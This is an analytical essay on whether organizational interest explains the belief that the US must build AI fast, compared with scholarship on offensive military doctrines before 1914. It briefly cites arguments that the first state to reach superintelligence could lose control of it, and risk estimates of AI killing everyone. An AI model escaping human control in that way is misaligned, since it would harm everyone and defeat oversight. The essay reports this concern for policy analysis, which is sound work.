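# Organizational interests and the belief that AI must be built fast

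## The belief that AI must be built fast, and the comparison with military doctrine

Many of the people who build, buy and regulate advanced artificial intelligence (AI) in the United States believe the country must develop it quickly, because China will otherwise get there first. People inside AI companies have a similar belief about their competitors. Critics are suspicious because the people who hold this view benefit from it, since it attracts money and discourages regulation. In the 1980s, several political scientists raised a similar suspicion about European armies before the First World War, whose commanders believed in attacking even though the weapons of the time favored defense. They explained this belief partly by arguing that attacking suited the armies' interests as organizations. Whether this explanation also applies to AI depends on what exactly people believe about the AI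 race and how much a software company resembles a general staff.

### The companies and the agencies

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models. The American ones include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google (whose laboratory is Google DeepMind), Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. All five and the chip designer Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary pact, in September 2026. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as pressing ahead, sounding optimistic and self-policing. Chinese competitors include DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax.

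In the US government, the Department of Defense buys AI for the armed forces. The Commerce Department controls which chips may go to China, and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models. Intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency try to work out what foreign developers can do. In China, the People's Liberation Army buys AI, the Cyberspace Administration regulates it, and the Ministry of State Security collects foreign secrets. What these Chinese bodies believe about a race is much harder to document, and the public record is mostly American. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) find that China does not obviously talk or act, at least in public, as though it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

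It is fair to say that an organization believes something when its leaders profess it and its planners take it for granted, even if many of its members have doubts. This is not quite the way a person holds a belief.

### One belief, two races

The race belief is the belief that one's own side must build advanced AI quickly because a rival will otherwise gain a serious advantage. It combines a forecast about the rival with a conclusion about what one's own side should do. That conclusion can be wrong even if the forecast is right, for instance if hurrying also speeds up the rival.

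"Grave" can mean very different things. The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan said that the country with the largest AI ecosystem would set global standards and reap economic and military benefits. Vice President Vance has worried that a pause could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) cites both statements while arguing against the idea of an AI race. The first describes an ordinary commercial and military lead. The second comes close to describing a decisive advantage, a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on every rival. The prospect of such an advantage would justify far greater risks.

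In the state race, the competitors are countries. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that the United States cannot pause because the Chinese will not, and that if they pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters" (quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has said that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of imperfect alignment, the fit between an AI system's goals and the goals people want it to have (quoted in Arbel and Tokson). Politicians in both parties hold this view. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, has warned that a country behind China on AI will fall behind everywhere.

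Developers use the same language with the US government. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes the companies' submissions on the Action Plan, in which OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" and Google described a "global AI competition" whose outcome would be determined by policy decisions.

The company race is between firms, and most of the leading ones are American. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he accused it and OpenAI of racing to self-improving superintelligence. People who believe in the company race fear that a less careful competitor will take the lead if their own firm slows down. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a stronger view, that the actual race to human-level AI is among these mostly American firms, and that the story of a US-China race for dominance began as a fiction.

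People easily shift from talking about the race between American AI companies to talking about the race between the United States and China, but the two have different implications for regulation. OpenAI and Anthropic are under the same government, which could slow both by law without either losing ground to the other. No government has that authority over both the United States and China. So an executive who says "we can't slow down, our competitor won't" about another American firm is giving a reason, perhaps without meaning to, for regulation that binds both firms, while an executive who says it about China is giving a reason against such regulation. The speed at which American firms overtake one another is also not evidence of the Chinese government's intentions.

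It also helps to distinguish talk of an AI race from an actual race. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018) assessed the dangers of both in *An AI race for strategic advantage*, including the temptation to cut corners on safety and a higher risk of conflict.

Belief in the race between states does not dictate one policy, either. In June 2026, Bessent said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, 2026). In early October, the president rejected appeals for joint safety work (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). By November, Bessent was saying that the two countries had to work together to reduce risks while still competing. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported plans for a dialogue on testing methods and a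 direct channel for alerts about serious incidents. None of this amounts to pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast the capabilities of the most advanced models improve, but it suggests that winning the race is not Bessent's only concern.

### What the armies gained

An offensive doctrine is a military's settled view that it should fight wars by attacking first and disarming the enemy. Van Evera (1984), in *The Cult of the Offensive*, describes how every European power adopted one between 1892 and 1913, although repeating rifles, machine guns, barbed wire and railroads had given defenders a large and growing advantage. Snyder (1984), in *The Ideology of the Offensive*, argued that a military's organizational needs may shape its doctrine more than the weapons of the day do. On this account, the armies believed in attack partly because the belief served their interests as organizations.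 The parallel claim about AI is that developers and security agencies believe it must be built fast partly because that belief serves their own organizational interests.

An organizational interest is whatever an organization itself stands to gain: autonomy, money, size, prestige and predictable work. Individual officers need not profit personally. In *Militarism*, a later draft chapter, Van Evera (2001) rejects the cruder theory that soldiers want war because they live by it. He found no evidence that armies profit from war as organizations, or think they do, and he cites a tsarist officer who complained that war "spoils the armies." In his account, armies want civilians to pay for military force. To persuade them, armies describe a world full of enemies, in which conquest is easy and force is useful, and civilians who believe this may then go to war because of it.

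When applied to AI, the argument about military doctrine is a milder accusation than it first sounds. It holds if a developer does better in a country that believes it is in a dangerous contest with China, even if nobody at the company wants such a contest.

Autonomy is an organization's freedom to run its affairs without interference from government, owners or the public. Van Evera thinks armies pursue it almost obsessively, for practical reasons. Civilians who lack the knowledge and authority to intervene cannot easily impose cuts or order the army to change how it works. An army with a monopoly of information about its own business is also hard to contradict. That monopoly makes threat inflation easier, which means presenting a rival as more capable or hostile than the evidence supports.

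A security dilemma arises when steps one state takes for its own safety make another less safe and provoke a response. *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Trager, 2024) explains that the dilemma gets worse when attack has the advantage, because neighbors are then more likely to see a threat in an army built only for protection. Arbel and Tokson think talk of an AI race can create such a dilemma. Each country reads the other's investment as aggressive intent and invests in reply, which the other takes as further proof of a race. Rendall and colleagues add that China may feel compelled to start racing even if it is not racing now. The belief in a race could therefore begin false and become true because enough people acted on it, whereas a general's false belief about the machine gun could not become true that way.

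### Pretext, interested belief and sound judgement

Suppose the head of a frontier developer tells Congress that a proposed licensing law would hand the lead to China, and suppose the law would also cost the company a great deal of money. The executive may not believe the warning, in which case it is a pretext. Or the executive may be sincere but have come to the view because it suits the company, after searching harder for evidence that supports it than for evidence against it. That is an interested belief. Psychologists call the process behind it motivated reasoning, in which people unknowingly weigh evidence in favor of a conclusion they have reason to want. Or the warning may be a sound judgment that also happens to be profitable.

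Van Evera's chapter has examples of the first two. In 1934 the Japanese admiral Suetsugu Nobumasa declared that even war with the United States was acceptable to the navy "if it will get us a budget." An officer who thinks like that and then warns the cabinet about American intentions is using a pretext. In the late 1950s, U.S. Air Force intelligence thought the "missile gap," a supposed Soviet lead in missiles, was larger than Army and Navy intelligence did, and the gap justified the Air Force's budget claims. But the estimates could have differed in this way without anyone lying.

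All three would lead people to say the same things in public, so public statements can't be used to distinguish them. Conduct and private talk are better evidence. *The three main doctrines* reproduces an account of background conversations with President Biden's senior officials, who were "unusually blunt in private" about keeping China from winning. People using a pretext would tend to drop it in private, so this is evidence of sincerity, though officials talking to outsiders on background are still managing an impression. But Rendall and colleagues point out that Washington has repeatedly loosened its export controls on advanced chips, and allowed Nvidia to ship its H200 to China under certain conditions. A government fully convinced that it was in a race would be unlikely to do that. They conclude that some promoters of the race story probably believe it and others may be exaggerating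 the threat on purpose, which seems to be about as much as the evidence supports.

One category can also turn into another over time. Van Evera uses "blowback" to describe a military repeating its arguments to civilians so often that it comes to believe them. Similarly, a company's engineers could sincerely believe an argument that its lobbyists invented a few years earlier. The remedy depends on the category. A leak may end a pretext by exposing it, but sincere believers have no hidden view to expose. An interested belief needs a corrective, meaning an institution, procedure or source of information that brings an organization's beliefs closer to the evidence.

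None of this settles whether the race belief is true. Showing that someone gains from a claim weakens their testimony but doesn't show that the claim is false. Suppose, for illustration, that a company would warn of a coming Chinese lead with probability 0.9 if one were coming, and with probability 0.8 if it were not. A listener who began at even odds should, after hearing the warning, put the chance of a Chinese lead at 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8), or about 53 percent. The warning provides almost no evidence for a Chinese lead, and none against it. For better evidence, the listener has to look at chips, budgets and the Chinese models themselves.

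### Where the comparison strains

Armies depend on government money, and the case for a large peacetime budget rests heavily on an enemy. AI developers depend instead on investors and customers, and the customers will pay for software that works whichever country is ahead. Basu reports that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion in September 2026 at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion, and that a leaked Anthropic prospectus laid out a path to more than $2 trillion. Sums like these create a pressure for speed that would exist even if China had no AI industry. The race between states probably affects a developer less through sales than through government, especially through how closely officials regulate the company. Security agencies fit the original theory better because they are publicly funded, as armies are.

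Military officers and AI researchers also have different career options. Van Evera distinguishes an establishment, whose members have only one buyer for their skills, from a profession, whose members have many. Officers belong to an establishment, and their careers depend on how it fares. AI researchers can change employers, which by his reasoning should weaken their stake in the growth of any one company. Being able to move weakens their stake in the industry's growth less, and those who own shares in their employer have a financial reason to want it to grow, which most officers lack.

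The two cases also differ in the evidence available. Commanders before 1914 had recent wars to learn from, so historians can compare what they believed with what they could have known. People who now believe AI must be built fast have no earlier race to superintelligence to learn from, so it is harder to show either that they have ignored the facts or that they have judged soundly.

The largest difference is that an AI race may endanger the winner too. Attacking in 1914 was ruinous, but a victorious army did not have to fear losing its country to its own weapons. Rendall and colleagues argue that the first state to reach superintelligence could lose control of it, and with it control of humanity's future. Some of the people building AI agree. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity," and Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the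 company, puts the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade above 10 percent. In the same month, people at the leading developers were publicly asking for a slower pace. No organization has an interest in its own extinction, so anyone who attributes the belief that AI must be built fast to organizational interest has to explain how people can see that danger and keep going. Part of the answer may be that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seems unacceptable to them, as Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Aleksandr Wang suggest in a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote.

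## Why armies preferred to attack: the organizational explanation of 1914

The German officers who planned the invasion of France knew its risks. Alfred von Schlieffen, who became chief of the general staff in 1891, and his successor, the younger Helmuth von Moltke, both recognized that they had too few troops and would struggle to supply them. They also saw that marching through neutral Belgium could bring new enemies into the war, and that the French might use their railways to rush men against the German right wing. Schlieffen's war games indicated that this French move could defeat the plan, and Joseph Joffre, the French commander, made it in 1914. Jack Snyder describes all this in *Civil-Military Relations and the Cult of the Offensive, 1914 and 1984* (1984) and asks why competent professionals went ahead anyway.

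Two other political scientists published on the problem that year. Barry Posen, in *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984), set out a general theory of what armies want and tested it on Britain, France and Germany between the world wars. Van Evera's 1984 article is mostly about how the belief in attack affected European politics once governments shared it. He refers readers to Snyder's work and his own dissertation for the origins of the belief. So the claim that organizational interest lay behind the offensives of 1914 rests mainly on Snyder's evidence.

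### Calculation, interest and simplification

Snyder's book traces war plans to a mixture of rational calculation, organizational interest and oversimplification. Calculation means weighing the actual military situation. Germany had enemies on both sides, and Russia needed about two months to deploy its whole army, so attacking France during that time made some sense. Planners follow organizational interest when they prefer a strategy because the army itself gains from it.

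Oversimplification has more to do with how much a staff can think through. Nobody can work out every way a war among five powers might go, so planners adopt a rule such as "attack is the best defense," teach it to thousands of officers, and then use it to interpret new evidence. For example, after the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 showed how much damage entrenched defenders could do, Schlieffen concluded that attackers would have to make a greater effort.

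An army could therefore adopt a disastrous plan without gaining anything from it, either by miscalculating or by clinging to a rule that had worked in 1870. Likewise, if the belief that AI must be built fast turned out to be wrong, that alone would not show that anyone's interests had produced it.

The evidence before 1914 was also less one-sided than the phrase "cult of the offensive" suggests. Koenigsberg's *Review Essay of Military Strategy and the Origins of the First World War* summarizes the historian Michael Howard's account of how European observers saw the war in Manchuria. Japanese infantry had stormed Russian trenches with bayonets and won, with terrible losses. Officers who came home believing in the bayonet had concluded from this recent war that attacks worked, though they caused many casualties.

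Some of their other arguments are harder to excuse. Van Evera quotes a mathematical proof by Ferdinand Foch, who later commanded the Allied armies, that better guns helped the attacker. Suppose 2,000 men attack 1,000, and everyone fires once a minute. The attackers fire 1,000 more bullets a minute than the defenders. If everyone can fire ten times a minute, the surplus grows to 10,000. But the attackers outshoot the defenders by two to one in both cases, and Foch left out that the attackers would be crossing open ground toward people behind cover.

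### What an army gains by attacking

The most basic advantage of attacking is that the staff can plan it in advance. An attacker picks the place and the hour and can work out the train timetables years ahead, while a defender has to wait to learn where the enemy is coming and then improvise. Snyder thinks planners favor attack partly because it calls for the least improvisation. Posen similarly argues that organizations run on routines, and that an army that strikes first can follow its own routines while disrupting the enemy's. Planners enjoy the certainty of such a plan in peacetime, even though it may not survive the first battle. The elder Helmuth von Moltke, who beat Austria in 1866 and France in 1870, denied that anyone could plan a whole campaign beforehand.

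A finished plan also makes the army harder to overrule. When the Kaiser asked in 1914 whether his troops could go east against Russia instead, the younger Moltke told him that "the deployment of millions cannot be improvised." Van Evera notes that many historians think German officers exaggerated the difficulty. Some have similar suspicions about the Russian generals who told their government that it could not mobilize against Austria alone.

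Armies also have a financial reason to prefer attack. Conquering a country usually takes more men and equipment than holding a line, so a general who persuades the government that it must be able to conquer has a case for a larger army. Snyder's plainest example comes from his own time, the early 1980s. Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet general staff, maintained that the Soviet Union could win a nuclear war with acceptable losses and needed to spend more. Defense Minister Dmitry Ustinov denied that such a war could be won, which left room for a smaller budget. Snyder only speculates that the quarrel arose from the budget, and each man may have formed his view of nuclear war first.

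Attacking brings an army prestige because it promises a short, cheap and decisive war for which the army gets the credit. A staff that forecast years of stalemate would have struggled to become popular. Prestige mattered more in Germany as the officer corps became less aristocratic. Snyder describes a generation of officers, including Erich Ludendorff, who were more often middle class than their predecessors, looked to the army for social standing, and pressed harder for money and an aggressive foreign policy.

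Attacking also protects an army's autonomy. If a war opens with a knockout blow, diplomats and politicians have little to do until it is over. A defensive war leaves time for negotiation and for ministers to question the army's decisions. Attacking is also supposed to require skills that civilians lack and amateurs can't learn quickly, which became the central issue in France.

Snyder's remaining mechanism has less to do with what the army gains. Officers spend their careers preparing for war, so they come to expect one, and if war is coming anyway, it makes sense to start it while the odds are good. "I believe a war to be unavoidable and: the sooner the better," the younger Moltke said in December 1912. An officer could come to think this way from the work itself, even in an army with all the money and freedom it wanted.

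Posen did not think that such preferences alone settle doctrine. His book compares organization theory with balance-of-power theory, in which governments watch for outside threats and overrule their soldiers when the danger grows. The evidence from the interwar years was mixed. Germany prepared to attack, but France, which had committed itself to attack in 1914, now prepared to defend, and British civilians pushed an air force devoted to bombing to build up its fighter defenses. So armies don't always get the offensive doctrine that organization theory expects them to want, and the French army of the 1930s wasn't even asking for it. The Niskanen Center summarizes later work in which Posen says doctrine also serves to show civilians what resources the army needs and to hold the army's own members together.

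### When the preference becomes policy

If armies always prefer to attack, that preference cannot explain why France and Russia adopted all-out offensive plans only between about 1910 and 1912. Snyder argues that relations between soldiers and civilians broke down, in a different way in each country. The preference for attack stayed within bounds where civilians understood military affairs and officers trusted them. Elsewhere, offensive plans let an army hide its quarrels with the government or within its own ranks. Thirty years later, in Good Authority's *Five lessons for China about 'peaceful rise' from 1914* (2014), Snyder still held that professional soldiers' taste for decisive offensives, combined with poor civilian oversight, had put Europe on a hair-trigger.

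He also thinks doctrines spread. General staffs read the same books and copied the armies they respected, and governments listened to their soldiers more in tense years. The Russian war minister, Vladimir Sukhomlinov, observed in 1909 that Russia's enemies were preparing rapid and decisive blows, and added, "We also must follow this example." Such copying makes the three national cases less independent than they look. If Russia attacked partly because Germany planned to, the Russian army's own interests explain less of the choice to attack.

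### France: attack as a defense of the professional army

After Napoleon, most French officers were monarchists or Bonapartists, and republican politicians feared they would stage a coup. The republicans wanted to cut military service from seven years to three, which officers thought would ruin the army as a profession. One officer, Georges Gilbert, tied the dispute to strategy. Everyone agreed that only disciplined, professional troops could carry out an attack, so if France had to attack, it needed the kind of army its officers wanted. Snyder titled his chapter on this "Offensive Strategy as an Institutional Defense."

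For some years officers had little need for the argument, because civilian leaders such as Léon Gambetta and Charles de Freycinet respected the army, supported it on funding and discipline, and persuaded it to accept three-year service. French war plans of the period combined attack and defense.

The Dreyfus affair ended this. A court-martial had wrongly convicted Alfred Dreyfus, a Jewish captain, of treason in 1894, and the campaign to clear him split the country. Republicans believed the army did not answer to civilian authority, while officers felt that outsiders were meddling in their affairs. A new war minister, Louis André, chose commanders for their politics, limited officers' disciplinary powers and wanted war plans to rely more on reservists. Conscripts' term of service fell to two years.

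Officers around Colonel Louis de Grandmaison then revived Gilbert's doctrine in a more extreme form. In 1911 the commander in chief, General Victor Michel, proposed a defensive line, manned partly by reservists, along the Belgian border, where the main German attack came three years later. Joffre and other senior generals used Grandmaison's ideas to discredit the proposal, and Michel lost his post to Joffre. By 1912 Joffre had declared that the army "no longer knows any other law than the offensive," and in 1913 he got three-year military service restored. He later described his war plan, Plan XVII, as little more than a plan for assembling the army, along with a full determination to attack once it had assembled.

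France is the best of Snyder's cases. The doctrine hardened when the army came under threat as an institution, and the length of service was a concrete link between attacking and the army's interests. French fear of Germany was also growing after 1911, which would have helped any general who wanted longer service. That fear explains the third year of service better than it explains Plan XVII, since a frightened country could have used the extra trained men to defend itself.

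### Germany: making the necessary possible

The German army had no quarrel with civilian leaders because they hardly interfered. Schlieffen got his job because he was next in line when the Kaiser dismissed Alfred von Waldersee for criticizing the Kaiser's decisions during a war game. Neither the Kaiser nor the ministers chose Schlieffen for his strategy. When Chancellor Bernhard von Bülow learned that the army planned to go through Belgium, he immediately deferred to Schlieffen. Gottlieb von Jagow, the foreign secretary, later dropped the matter after a memorandum from the younger Moltke. Snyder adds that the civilians could have pressed harder but chose not to, partly because a quick, decisive war appealed to them too.

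By 1897 Schlieffen had concluded that an attack on France had to pass through Belgium, because the frontier in Alsace-Lorraine was narrow and easy to defend. His full plan of 1905 called for most of the army to take Belgium and northern France in three or four weeks, encircle Paris, and then turn to face Russia. The elder Moltke, who by the 1890s thought the defender had the advantage, had wanted instead to defend in the west and make only a limited attack in the east. The general staff refused to consider this alternative after Schlieffen's appointment.

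The staff used a war game to protect that decision. Games around the turn of the century had shown that a small German force could hold off a French attack. In 1912, after Austria-Hungary objected to how little help it would get against Russia, the staff ran another game, in which Germany sent its main force east. The French broke into Alsace-Lorraine before the Germans could win in Russia, but the staff had added Belgian and Dutch troops to the attackers and cut the number of German defenders to an unrealistic level. Snyder calls this rigging. It is better evidence of bias than the Schlieffen Plan itself, because an unbiased staff could have arrived at the plan by being too pessimistic about the alternatives.

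Earlier versions of the plan listed its dangers, but later drafts dropped the warnings even though nobody had solved the problems. Snyder titled his chapter on this "The 'Necessary' Is Possible." The officers reasoned that Germany could not survive a long war, so it had to win a short one, and therefore a plan for winning a short one had to work. The last step doesn't follow, but the reasoning helps explain how people can see a grave danger in their own plan and carry on. The German staff compared its plan with alternatives that it had already dismissed as worse.

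It is hard to tell how much of this was self-interest. An offensive gave the general staff prestige and kept politicians out of its business, but Germany, lying between France and Russia, had good reason to fear a long war on two fronts. Some scholars doubt that Schlieffen's plan was so offensive. The Strategy Bridge's *A Re-Examination of the Schlieffen Plan* reports Terence Holmes's view that Schlieffen meant to counterattack in a two-front war, and that Snyder misread him.

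The plan also suited German foreign policy badly. The diplomats wanted to win minor victories by applying pressure, as they tried to do in Morocco in 1905. They couldn't make a limited threat with an army that could mobilize only by starting a European war.

### Russia: two offensives and one army

Defeat by Japan had left Russia weak, and its 1910 war plan was defensive. Over the next two years the army recovered and planned to attack instead. This made some sense, since Russian planners knew that most of the German army would go to France first. Attacking either Germany or Austria-Hungary could have been reasonable, but Russia chose to attack both without enough troops for either attack.

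Yuri Danilov of the Russian general staff, a pessimist, doubted that Russia could resist Germany without France, so he wanted to attack East Prussia before the Germans could defeat the French. Mikhail Alekseev, who was responsible for the Austrian front, thought his forces could easily beat the Austrians and then deal with Germany. Most field commanders agreed with Alekseev because his plan took them over flat country, while Danilov's required difficult maneuvers against strong defenses. Each man's plan also suited his job, although both had held these preferences before they were appointed.

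Danilov and his rival both had powerful friends, and no civilian could choose between them, so the army gave each an offensive. When Danilov's attack came, the Russians hurried into East Prussia in two separate pincers to take pressure off France, and the division of their forces led to their defeat.

The Russian plan was too ambitious because two factions each got what they wanted, and together their demands exceeded what the country could do. A love of attacking doesn't explain this well, since Danilov's 1910 plan had been defensive and Snyder accepts that there were sound reasons for changing it. Snyder later used bargains of this kind to explain why empires overexpand. Such bargains are a distinct way for organizational interests to produce a bad policy, and they can do so even if each faction's own proposal is defensible.

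### How the belief made war likelier in July 1914

On 28 June 1914 a Bosnian Serb killed the heir to the Austrian throne in Sarajevo. Austria-Hungary, with German backing, sent Serbia an ultimatum on 23 July and declared war five days later. Russia supported Serbia, France was Russia's ally, and Britain was loosely aligned with both. Van Evera tries to show how leaders' belief in the strength of attack, whether or not it was correct, turned this Balkan quarrel into a general war.

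He expects five effects when they do: more aggressive foreign policies, a greater reward for moving first, more fear of losing ground later, riskier diplomacy and tighter secrecy. He extends the list to ten in a later article, *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*.

Preemption means acting first because whoever acts first gains. Van Evera argues that the incentive to preempt depends on three factors, which in effect multiply: how secretly a state can mobilize (call up its reservists and move them to the front), how far a secret head start would shift the ratio of forces, and how much territory the new ratio would let the state take or hold. If any of these is zero, the state has no reason to hurry. Belief in the offensive leads states to overestimate the third factor. On 29 July Joffre warned the French cabinet that each day's delay in calling up reservists would mean losing ten to twelve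 miles of French territory.

Van Evera calculates that the head start could have been at most two to four days, because governments noticed most of their rivals' secret preparations within 6 to 18 hours and responded in one or two days. Leaders talked as though a lead of one to three days would matter, so by their own standard there was something to gain. The governments tried to hide four of the five steps that he treats as possible preemption.

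Snyder disagrees on this point. He finds that no army thought two days would decide the war. All the armies had placed their assembly points well back from the frontier to be safe from surprise, and they did not all rush to mobilize after Austria's ultimatum. He thinks Russia hurried mainly to stop Germany from surprising France. Van Evera concedes that direct evidence of motives is scarce and concludes only that the war was "in some modest measure preemptive."

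His evidence on "windows" is stronger. A window is a period in which a state can fight on better terms than it expects to have later, and a war to exploit one is preventive. Russia planned to enlarge its peacetime army by 40 percent, and its officer corps by 29 percent, over four years. On 18 July Jagow wrote to one of his ambassadors that Russia would be ready to fight in a few years and would then crush Germany by numbers. He said he did not want a preventive war, but that Germany should not shirk one if the occasion arose. Chancellor Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg admitted during the war that "in a certain sense it was a preventive war."

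This fear made sense only if superior numbers could win battles quickly. If the Germans had believed that trenches and machine guns would hold off a larger army, they could have let Russia complete its program. Germany had also helped to create the danger that alarmed it in 1914 by enlarging its own army after 1912, to which Russia and France responded with larger increases.

The main continental powers all decided that 1914 was a good year to fight, and they could hardly all have been right. Belief in attack can't fully explain this. In *Better Now than Later* (2014), Snyder attributes much of it to each power's domestic politics and its worries about its allies. France and Russia, for instance, each feared facing Germany alone in a later crisis, so fighting together in 1914 looked better.

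Secrecy was harmful mostly because it kept people from knowing what their actions would set off. The German plan required the army to seize the Belgian fortress of Liège before the Belgians could prepare its defense, so the attack had to begin as soon as Germany mobilized. The officers kept this so secret that Bethmann Hollweg did not know about it, and possibly the Kaiser didn't either. Germany's civilian leaders therefore never made clear to the other powers that for Germany mobilization meant war. The British, who might have urged Russia not to mobilize, spent the crisis on peace schemes that assumed there would still be time to talk after it did.

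Austria and Germany also practiced brinkmanship. They hoped to crush Serbia quickly, present the rest of Europe with a fait accompli, and then be conciliatory. The speed meant to prevent interference also left Russia, France and Britain no time to warn Germany how they would react. Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, also could not ask Russia to limit itself to defensive preparations, because Russia had no defensive plan.

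Threat inflation helped bring Germany to this point. According to Van Evera, German military spokesmen exaggerated both the danger to the country and the benefits of empire because this served the army. Some officials were calmer in private. Alfred von Kiderlen-Wächter of the foreign office remarked in 1910 that nobody else would start a war if Germany didn't conjure one up. But the public believed the warnings, whether or not the people who first raised them did, and the government came under pressure from the opinion it had allowed others to stir up. Bethmann Hollweg complained in 1909 that nobody could conduct a foreign policy with the extreme nationalists, whom he called idiots.

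Van Evera's boldest claim is that without the cult of the offensive, the quarrel between Austria and Serbia in July 1914 would in all likelihood have been a minor disturbance that Europe soon forgot. Nobody can test that, but his narrower claim, that the Schlieffen Plan was a sensible response to the world its planners imagined, is more persuasive. If attackers had had the advantage, Germany would have been right to strike France early and accept the risk of British intervention. The premise was wrong, and officers who reasoned carefully from it would only have become surer of the plan.

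### The opening offensives

The Kaiser told his departing troops that they would be home before the leaves fell. An observer in Berlin reported that the general staff expected to defeat France within four weeks, and one general predicted it would take two.

On 22 August alone about 27,000 French soldiers died as their army attacked along the frontier. At the end of the month the Germans destroyed a Russian army at Tannenberg in East Prussia and took some 90,000 prisoners. By then, according to American Heritage, every plan had failed. The war went on for four more years and, by the figures Koenigsberg cites, killed 9.5 million of the 65 million soldiers mobilized.

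Snyder also describes the strategic harm that the offensives did to the countries that launched them. The German attack brought Britain into the war, the French attack used up men whom Joffre needed to stop the Germans in the north, and the Russians lost troops and equipment in East Prussia that they could have used against Austria-Hungary. Van Evera thinks the German offensive got as far as it did only because the French plan was just as bad. He thinks that if Joffre had kept his troops in defensive positions instead of sending them into Alsace-Lorraine, they would have beaten the Germans at the border.

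## Objections to the explanation, and four tests for an interested belief

The failure of the 1914 offensives doesn't show why the armies chose them. Two years after Snyder and Van Evera published their articles, the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that governments had needed offensive plans for foreign policy reasons, regardless of what their generals gained from them. Other critics have questioned whether German officers expected a quick victory, and whether armies prefer attacking to defending.

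### Allies on the far side of the enemy

An army that can only hold its own frontier is of little use to an ally elsewhere. Sagan (1986), in *1914 Revisited*, points out that Russia had to be able to attack Austria-Hungary to protect Serbia, France had to be able to attack Germany to protect Russia, and Germany had to be able to attack Russia to protect Austria-Hungary. Governments that wanted more territory also needed offensive plans. He accepts that striking first in 1914 would have been less tempting if every power had adopted a defensive doctrine, but thinks this would also have left exposed allies without protection. In 1938 and 1939, France had a defensive strategy and could do little to help its Eastern European allies against Nazi Germany.

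Sagan also thinks the plans were less foolish than they look in hindsight. The German army went around the French fortresses and came close to Paris. Machine guns raised the ratio of forces an attacker needed but didn't make every position safe, so he prefers to ask what ratio was needed at a particular place. The German plan also took advantage of circumstances such as Russia's slow mobilization and the chance of capturing the Belgian rail junction at Liège intact.

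This explains well why France and Russia wanted to be able to attack, but it explains less well why the armies attacked the way they did. If the German staff had cared most about protecting Austria-Hungary, it would have sent more troops east, but it rigged its 1912 war game to make that option fail. France could have met the first German attack from defensive positions and attacked afterwards. Organizational interest may therefore have affected the form of the offensives more than the decision to attack. Similarly, a government may have sound reasons to want capable AI soon, while the developers' interests affect how fast they think they must build it and with how few restrictions.

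### What the German staff expected

Lieber (2007) makes a more damaging objection in *The New History of World War I and What It Means*. He argues that German leaders provoked the war to dominate Europe and knew it would probably be long and bloody. If so, they did not have the illusion Van Evera attributes to them.

Much of the evidence comes from the historian Stig Förster's work on German records. The elder Moltke thought it very unlikely that anyone could repeat Germany's rapid victory over France, because every country now had railways. Schlieffen and the younger Moltke had similar worries, and internal documents warned that without a rapid victory the war would turn into enormous battles of attrition. The staff also decided not to invade the Netherlands, because a neutral neighbor would give Germany access to overseas goods, which would matter far more in a long war. Lieber adds that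 some of the officers who best understood the danger of a long war were also among the keenest to start a war.

But someone can doubt that a short war is likely and still plan for one. 1914-1918-online's *Armaments and War Planning in Their Political Dimensions* describes how German planning assumed a powerful opening offensive while the younger Moltke had growing doubts. This resembles Snyder's account of officers who dropped the warnings from a plan because they saw no other way to win. Lieber's evidence does make it harder to say that the whole German staff sincerely believed in easy conquest, but it has much less bearing on France, where Joffre and Grandmaison had their own reasons for attacking.

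Terence Zuber, a military historian and former US Army officer, goes further. As Lieber recounts, Zuber argues that Schlieffen's famous plan of 1905 was never a war plan. In his account, Schlieffen wrote it to get a bigger army, and he included units that still did not exist in 1914. Schlieffen kept the document among his personal papers, and his daughters inherited it. Critics reply that other German plans contained many of the same aims. If Zuber is right, the army's interest in money explains the document better, but the document was a pretext and is no longer evidence of a sincere belief. Only private papers could reveal whether the belief was sincere, and historians of AI companies may face the same problem.

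### An army that chose to defend

After the First World War the French army adopted a defensive doctrine. Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, describes its "methodical battle," in which commanders would tightly control every engagement and rely on massed artillery. Infantry would advance only in short bounds, behind heavy tanks, and only when success was very likely. According to History of War's review of *The Seeds of Disaster*, Robert Doughty's book on the doctrine, much of French industry lay close to the eastern border and the public wanted shorter military service. By the early 1930s conscripts served for only a year.

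In *Imagining War*, Kier (1999) uses this period to argue that armies have no built-in preference for attack. Civilians decide how long conscripts serve, and an army's response depends on its culture, meaning its officers' shared assumptions about war and how an army should do its job. French officers assumed that men with a year's training could defend but could not carry out a complicated attack. When politicians shortened the term of service, the officers therefore concluded that France had to defend.

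Before 1914, Georges Gilbert had used nearly the same assumption to argue for long service. The later officers started from the short service they had been given. If an army's interests always pushed it toward attack, as the simple version of the theory holds, the loss of long service should have set off another campaign like the one before 1914. It did not, so the simple version fails in this case.

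A defender of the theory could reply that methodical battle also served the army's interests, since it put the staff in control and left little to improvisation. That may be true, but if the same interest can explain both attack and defense, the theory risks fitting any outcome. Its defenders need to say what evidence would count against it.

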